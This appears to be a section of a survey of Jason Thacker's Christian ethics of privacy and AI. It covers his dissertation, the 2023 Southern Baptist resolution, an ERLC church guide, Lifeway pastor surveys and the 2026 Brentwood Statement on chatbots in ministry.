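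Thacker objects to basing privacy on autonomy because that makes privacy a claim people press for themselves. He borrowed the point from the theologian John Kilner, who warns that rights cut off from human dignity can turn into self-assertion with no regard for others. Thacker argued that if privacy rests on dignity, defending it means first of all defending other people, especially the vulnerable. Christians elsewhere have made similar criticisms. *Defending privacy* (2023), from the British religious think tank Theos, accepts that individuals have lost too much control to companies but calls control over one's own data too narrow an idea to address the wider moral risks.

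In the third chapter, Thacker compares modern philosophical theories of privacy with natural law, the tradition that people can know basic moral goods by reasoning about human nature. He uses natural law to define and support privacy as a moral good. This could help him persuade readers who do not accept the Bible, since natural-law arguments are supposed to be open to anyone. Those readers may still ask why they need the image of God if reason is enough.

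The fourth chapter makes the biblical argument. Thacker takes a "status-based" view of the image of God, so a person need not be able to reason or choose to bear it. This gives his view an advantage over theories based on autonomy. A baby or a patient with advanced dementia cannot decide who should see a medical record, so a theory that starts from choice needs a further explanation of why either has any privacy to protect. On Thacker's view, they have the same right to privacy as everyone else. He also draws on biblical passages that present people as individuals and as members of a community.

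In the fifth chapter, Thacker combines these arguments into an idea he calls "privacy as dependency". It probably follows from his picture of individuals in community. Each person has an inner life that others may not simply take over, but people also depend on God and on one another, and they have to let doctors, banks and friends know things about them. On this reading, privacy is more a duty of care for everyone who holds knowledge about someone else than a way for individuals to keep others out.

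Thacker then applies the idea to informational capitalism, the part of the economy that makes money from personal data. Suppose a woman downloads a free budgeting app and clicks "agree" without reading the terms. The firm behind the app records what she buys, where she goes and how late at night she checks her balance. It works out that she is short of money and sells her profile to a company that offers expensive loans.

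If privacy means control over one's own information, the firm has a fair defence, because she had control and gave it away. She would have to show that her consent was faulty, perhaps because the terms were too long to read, and the remedy would naturally be a clearer form. On Thacker's theory, a clearer form would not be enough, because her right comes from what she is and a click cannot cancel it. The firm would still have wronged her by using her weakness against her. The 2019 Statement had already said that consent cannot justify every use of personal data, and the dissertation supplies a reason. The argument from dependency also covers people who never clicked anything. If the app reads her messages and learns that her sister is getting divorced, her consent does not cover her sister.

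The theory is less helpful in deciding which uses of data are acceptable. The woman's bank may build a very similar profile to notice when a thief is using her card. Thacker's concern for the vulnerable suggests asking whether the profile protects or exploits her, but many cases fall in between, such as an advertisement for something she is glad to buy. Another Christian work on the subject, Houston Christian University's *Economics, Privacy, and Christian Ethics* (2025), gives more weight to these benefits. Its author grants that customers can hardly oversee what companies do, but thinks the system makes people "genuinely better off" and that a radical move away from commercial capitalism would be extremely harmful.

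A defender of autonomy would add that if the woman's consent does not settle the matter, someone else has to decide for her. Thacker raised this problem in 2022 when he asked "Who decides who decides?", a question he borrowed from Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. He could answer, as the Statement's drafters did, that consent is always necessary but never enough. However, that answer would again face Swamidass's objection that medical researchers often do good work without consent. The dissertation gives him a better answer. If privacy exists to protect dignity, researchers could study old patient records without asking each patient, as long as they protected the patients' identities and used the results to help the sick.

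## What has Thacker done on AI since chatbots became common?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Thacker has worked on AI mainly through Southern Baptist organizations, and much of that work has been practical advice for pastors.

### The convention's 2023 resolution

Messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution on AI in New Orleans on June 13, 2023. Perry (2023) reported in *SBC passes resolutions on the Great Commission work of women* that the committee on resolutions received 23 proposals and put nine to a vote. Kristen Ferguson, the committee's vice chair, told Baptist Press in a story republished by the Biblical Recorder that the recent popularity of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) had convinced the committee it was time to act.

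The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* cites the 2019 Statement and addresses some of the same topics. Messengers declared that human worth does not depend on what people contribute to society, and that people alone are morally responsible for the AI they make and use. They asked users to be honest and never to deceive others for unjust gain. They also called on leaders in government and industry to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" the technology with great care, but did not ask for any particular law.

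Churches do not have to follow Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) resolutions. The SBC's *Resolutions* page defines a resolution as an expression of opinion or concern, which does not direct even the SBC's own agencies to act. Richard Land, the former ERLC president, wrote in the Christian Post (2023) that resolutions do not bind anyone's conscience but are a serious sign of where Southern Baptists agree. They matter more to the ERLC, which tries to stay close to what messengers have adopted. Leatherwood, its president at the time, said the resolution would become the cornerstone of its AI advocacy, according to *SBC messengers adopt 'historic' resolution on the ethics of AI* (McWhorter, 2023).

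Thacker contributed to the resolution, but it is unclear how much. He was a consultant to the committee and spoke at its press conference after the vote, where he said that until ChatGPT most people had kept AI "at arm's length". Leatherwood credited the committee with crafting the text. However, the Baptist convention of Maryland and Delaware lists the same text as the work of Keith Myer, a messenger from Salisbury, Maryland (Myer 2023, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*). Either the committee accepted Myer's draft unchanged or the Maryland page reproduces the committee's final version. Whoever wrote the resolution drew on the 2019 Statement, because the phrase "God alone has the power to create life" comes from its Article 12. So Thacker influenced the resolution at least through his earlier work, but there is no good reason to call him its author.

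### A university's AI initiative and a guide for churches

In August 2024 Thacker helped Southwest Baptist University, in Bolivar, Missouri, launch an AI initiative. The university's president, Rick Melson, wanted students in every programme to learn how to use AI in their own field. Pathway's *Thacker to Help Launch SBU's Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) announced that on August 12, after a faculty panel, Thacker would give a talk with the same title as his 2022 book, *Following Jesus in a Digital Age*, and lead a workshop on generative AI in the classroom. The announcement mentions no role for him beyond that day.

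On September 25, 2025, the ERLC published *The Work of Our Hands*, a 39-page practical guide with six theological principles and twelve scenarios that a church might face. The agency credits the guide to its research team, and RaShan Frost, the director of research, wrote the foreword. Commenting on its release, Thacker said that churches could no longer keep AI at arm's length (Foley, 2025, *ERLC warns against use of artificial intelligence to write sermons*). Thacker probably helped to write the guide. It describes people as "dependent individuals in community", which is close to the argument of his dissertation, and says that tools disciple their users, which is the thesis of his 2022 book.

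In the first scenario, several men who are starting new churches discuss how they prepare sermons. Many have other jobs and little time. One uses AI to outline a Bible passage, gather material and find simple explanations of difficult verses. Another sees no problem with a pastor he knows preaching AI-drafted sermons after light editing, because the pastor still delivers them himself.

The ERLC says it is generally "unwise and unethical" to let AI replace sermon preparation. Its main reason is that studying a passage is supposed to change the preacher before he teaches it, so a pastor who skips the study loses something even if the sermon is good. It adds that AI systems make mistakes and may favour interpretations that Baptists reject. As a rule, it advises pastors to use AI only after they have done their own research and exegesis, the close study of what a passage means.

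The guide is more permissive about other uses. A church whose new neighbours speak little English may use AI translation, preferably with a native speaker checking the results, while it trains a leader who speaks their language. A pastor without a secretary may use an AI assistant for routine administration if nobody is misled into thinking a person is replying, but the ERLC asks him to consider first whether a volunteer would like to do the work.

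### The Lifeway surveys

The Brentwood Statement followed two surveys by Lifeway Research. *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a phone survey of 1,003 senior Protestant pastors, conducted between September 2 and 24, 2025. Lifeway drew a random sample from a list of all Protestant churches and weighted the answers by region and church size. The margin of error is 3.3 percentage points.

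The pastors described their own use of AI for ministry:

| Answer | All Protestant pastors | Baptist pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Regular user | 10% | 6% |
| Experimenting | 32% | 29% |
| Waiting for better examples | 18% | not reported |
| Intentionally avoiding it | 18% | 20% |
| Ignoring it | 20% | 22% |

The remaining 3 percent were not sure. Eighty-four percent worried about errors, 81 percent about unreliable sources, and 62 percent that users do not disclose AI's part in their work. Just over half of respondents, including two-thirds of Baptists, chose the more theological concern that God has always shared his word through people and AI is not a person.

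Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an online survey, conducted between September 2 and 7, 2025, of 1,200 Americans who attend a Protestant church at least monthly. The respondents came from an existing national panel, and the margin of error is 3.2 points. Sixty-one percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28 percent were not and 11 percent were unsure. The question did not cover their reasons, so the concerns could range from false teaching to laziness among pastors. Forty-four percent saw nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to help prepare a sermon, and 43 percent disagreed.

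These answers were seven months old when the drafters met. *New Research* from Barna, another firm that surveys churches, reports that 24 percent of pastors write or edit sermons with AI's help. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figure cannot show growth since the Lifeway survey, but it suggests that the drafters were right to give sermons so much attention.

### The Brentwood Statement

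On April 10, 2026, pastors, professors and representatives of SBC bodies met at Lifeway's headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, to work on a statement about AI in ministry. Thacker was its principal drafter. Lifeway published it on June 8, the day before the convention's annual meeting opened in Orlando. In *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings* (Waggoner, 2026), Thacker said he hoped to help churches "critically engage these tools, not uncritically embrace nor reject them". The convention's messengers had used almost the same wording in 2023.

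Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) has a preamble and seven principles for ministers:

1. Pursue wisdom. Ministers should ask whether and how they ought to use a tool, as well as whether they can.
2. Champion God-given dignity. People bear God's image and machines do not, so ministers must not hand the work of making disciples to a machine.
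3. Promote truth and fidelity. Churches should teach their members to recognise misinformation, which AI can now produce in huge quantities.
4. Cultivate trust and integrity. Ministers should be open about their use of AI, check what it tells them and reject plagiarism.
5. Protect privacy. Churches should be very careful about what they upload, and about what AI reveals to them.
6. Represent and proclaim the kingdom of God. AI can help missionaries and evangelists but cannot take their place.
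7. Model faithful leadership. Pastors should teach their people to think critically about AI.

The 2019 Statement covered war, policing, medicine and public policy. The Brentwood Statement left those subjects out and was written for one profession. Its first principle opens by denying that technology is neutral, whereas the 2019 Statement denied only that the *use* of AI is neutral. Thacker had developed the view that technology itself is not neutral in his books.

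The document ends with a list of people thanked for their "cooperation and support", including the presidents of all six SBC seminaries, the convention's Executive Committee and the ERLC, so both Mohler and Lenow are on it. The heads of the SBC's two mission boards are not, although Lifeway invited every SBC body to take part and one of the principles is largely about missions. The list shows that the Statement had wide support among the denomination's leaders, but not what ordinary pastors think of it.

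### Preparing a sermon with a chatbot

The Brentwood Statement allows ministers to use AI in "brainstorming, researching, writing, editing, and more" if they do so wisely. For example, a pastor preparing a sermon on the prodigal son may ask a chatbot how a father in first-century Judea would have taken a son's request for his inheritance. The pastor must verify the answer, because these systems often make mistakes, and he must be willing to tell his church what he did.

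If a pastor asks the chatbot for the whole sermon and preaches it as his own, the Statement forbids this for two reasons. Passing off the work of "someone or something" as one's own is plagiarism, and a pastor who leaves the studying to a machine has abandoned part of his calling. If he told the congregation that a chatbot had written the sermon, he would no longer be deceiving anyone, but the second objection would still apply.

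Most pastors who use AI probably fall between these cases. Our pastor might write a detailed outline, have the chatbot turn it into a full draft and then rewrite half of it. The drafters permit help with writing but require that whatever carries a minister's name be his own work. They also warn against "overreliance" without defining it, so he has to decide for himself whether the sermon is still his.

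The ERLC's guide is more useful here because it gives a pastor an order of work, with study first and the chatbot afterwards. The Brentwood drafters did not repeat that rule, and by listing brainstorming they seem to allow AI at the start. A pastor who begins with a chatbot's ideas may never find out what he would have seen in the passage himself, which was the ERLC's main worry.

The rule on openness is also incomplete. It calls for ministers to discuss "any use" of AI with fellow leaders, staff, volunteers and the wider church. Taken literally, that would include a grammar checker, and the rule does not specify whether a pastor should announce his use of AI every Sunday or explain it once a year. This matters because, if his congregation resembles Lifeway's sample, more than four in ten of the people listening will disapprove.

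A pastor might also ask why using a chatbot is worse than borrowing from commentaries, as preachers have always done. The ERLC's argument about how study affects the preacher is a partial answer, but it would apply equally to a printed book of ready-made sermons. The argument is against skipping the work, and AI makes that much easier.

### Counselling and members' data

The drafters are firmer about counselling. They write that AI should "never replace" counselling, personal discipleship or mentoring, because it is impersonal however well it imitates human contact. A counsellor could still use AI to find reading material under this rule. The rule does not settle the case of a church member who sees a counsellor each month and talks to a chatbot on bad nights in between.

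In a harder case from the ERLC's guide, a woman facing a long waiting list for biblical counselling asks her pastor about a service that uses a chatbot for talk therapy. The ERLC strongly discourages using the service and tells the pastor to step in himself, with help from women's ministry leaders and, where necessary, professionals. This is good advice for a church that has such people, but in a small church without them, the woman may be choosing between a chatbot and nothing. Neither document offers evidence about which would leave her better off.

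The drafters do not ban uploading personal data outright, but they warn that companies may train their systems on it, and they call consent "requisite" though not sufficient. For example, a church secretary might want a public chatbot to turn the prayer list, with its illnesses and family troubles, into a newsletter. The secretary would need permission from everyone on the list, and should still ask whether the upload serves them. The drafters leave open whether removing the names would be enough.

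Swamidass's objection to the same word in the 2019 Statement is weak here, because a church can easily ask its members and a newsletter is not life-saving research.

The drafters also warn that leaders may learn things about their members through AI that it is unwise for them to know. The ERLC's guide gives the example of a church that buys software that fills in the gaps on visitors' cards with information from outside sources. It advises the church not to use those features and to get to know its visitors in person.

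### Reception

There appears to be little published criticism of the Brentwood Statement. The nearest thing to a stricter view is *Why We Must Not Use AI In Ministry* (Smith, 2025), an open letter published sixteen months before the statement and addressed to Jay Owen, a popular advocate of AI in churches. Smith complains that the case for adopting chatbots is merely pragmatic. Thacker and the other drafters share Smith's suspicion of efficiency as a goal, but they reject a general ban. Owen's enthusiasm shows that some people also favor looser rules.

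There is also no clear example of a church or convention formally adopting the Statement, though it has circulated. The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026) reprinted Lifeway's press release, and Finish the Race's *Should AI Ever Replace Your Pastor?* summarised the text.

Alabama Baptists passed their own resolution at their state meeting on November 17 and 18, 2026. It declared that "no machine bears the image of God". That statement is close to Thacker's own views, but the passages quoted by Yaffee (2026), in *'No machine bears the image of God'*, mention neither him nor the Brentwood Statement. The resolution was also more direct about policy, urging elected leaders and developers to make sure that AI does not advance faster than people can understand, test and govern it.

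### Companions, regulation, consciousness and catastrophic risk

The evidence for Thacker's views on these subjects in 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect. It comes from the ERLC's September 2025 guide, which does not name him as a writer, and the June 2026 Brentwood Statement, which he drafted for a group.

The guide deals with AI companions at some length. In its last scenario, a lonely teenage boy has withdrawn from other people and become attached to a chatbot, and his parents discover that he has discussed sexuality and self-harm with it. The ERLC recommends honest conversation, shared access to his devices, full use of parental controls and professional help "as needed". It doubts that a ban alone would work, since the boy finds the chatbot easier than people. Most of this is sensible, but professional help should come first when a child is talking about self-harm. The ERLC also criticises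 companies for presenting conversation with machines as normal, and says that people who humanise machines end up dehumanising themselves. Thacker made much the same argument in *The Age of AI*.

The ERLC tells policymakers to "wake up" to what chatbots are doing to young people, but it does not propose a law. The Brentwood document does not discuss legislation.

They come closer to the question of machine consciousness when they write that AI tools "are not moral subjects" and cannot experience salvation. As in 2019, they discuss a machine's moral and spiritual status without first making an argument about whether it could have feelings or suffer.

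The Brentwood Statement gives even less attention to catastrophic risk. It says that God controls the development of AI and that "nothing will be created that surprises Him", which resembles the reassurance at the end of *The Age of AI* and has the same weakness. But the statement advises ministers about their own work, so the absence of any discussion of systems that escape human control is weak evidence of what Thacker now thinks about them.
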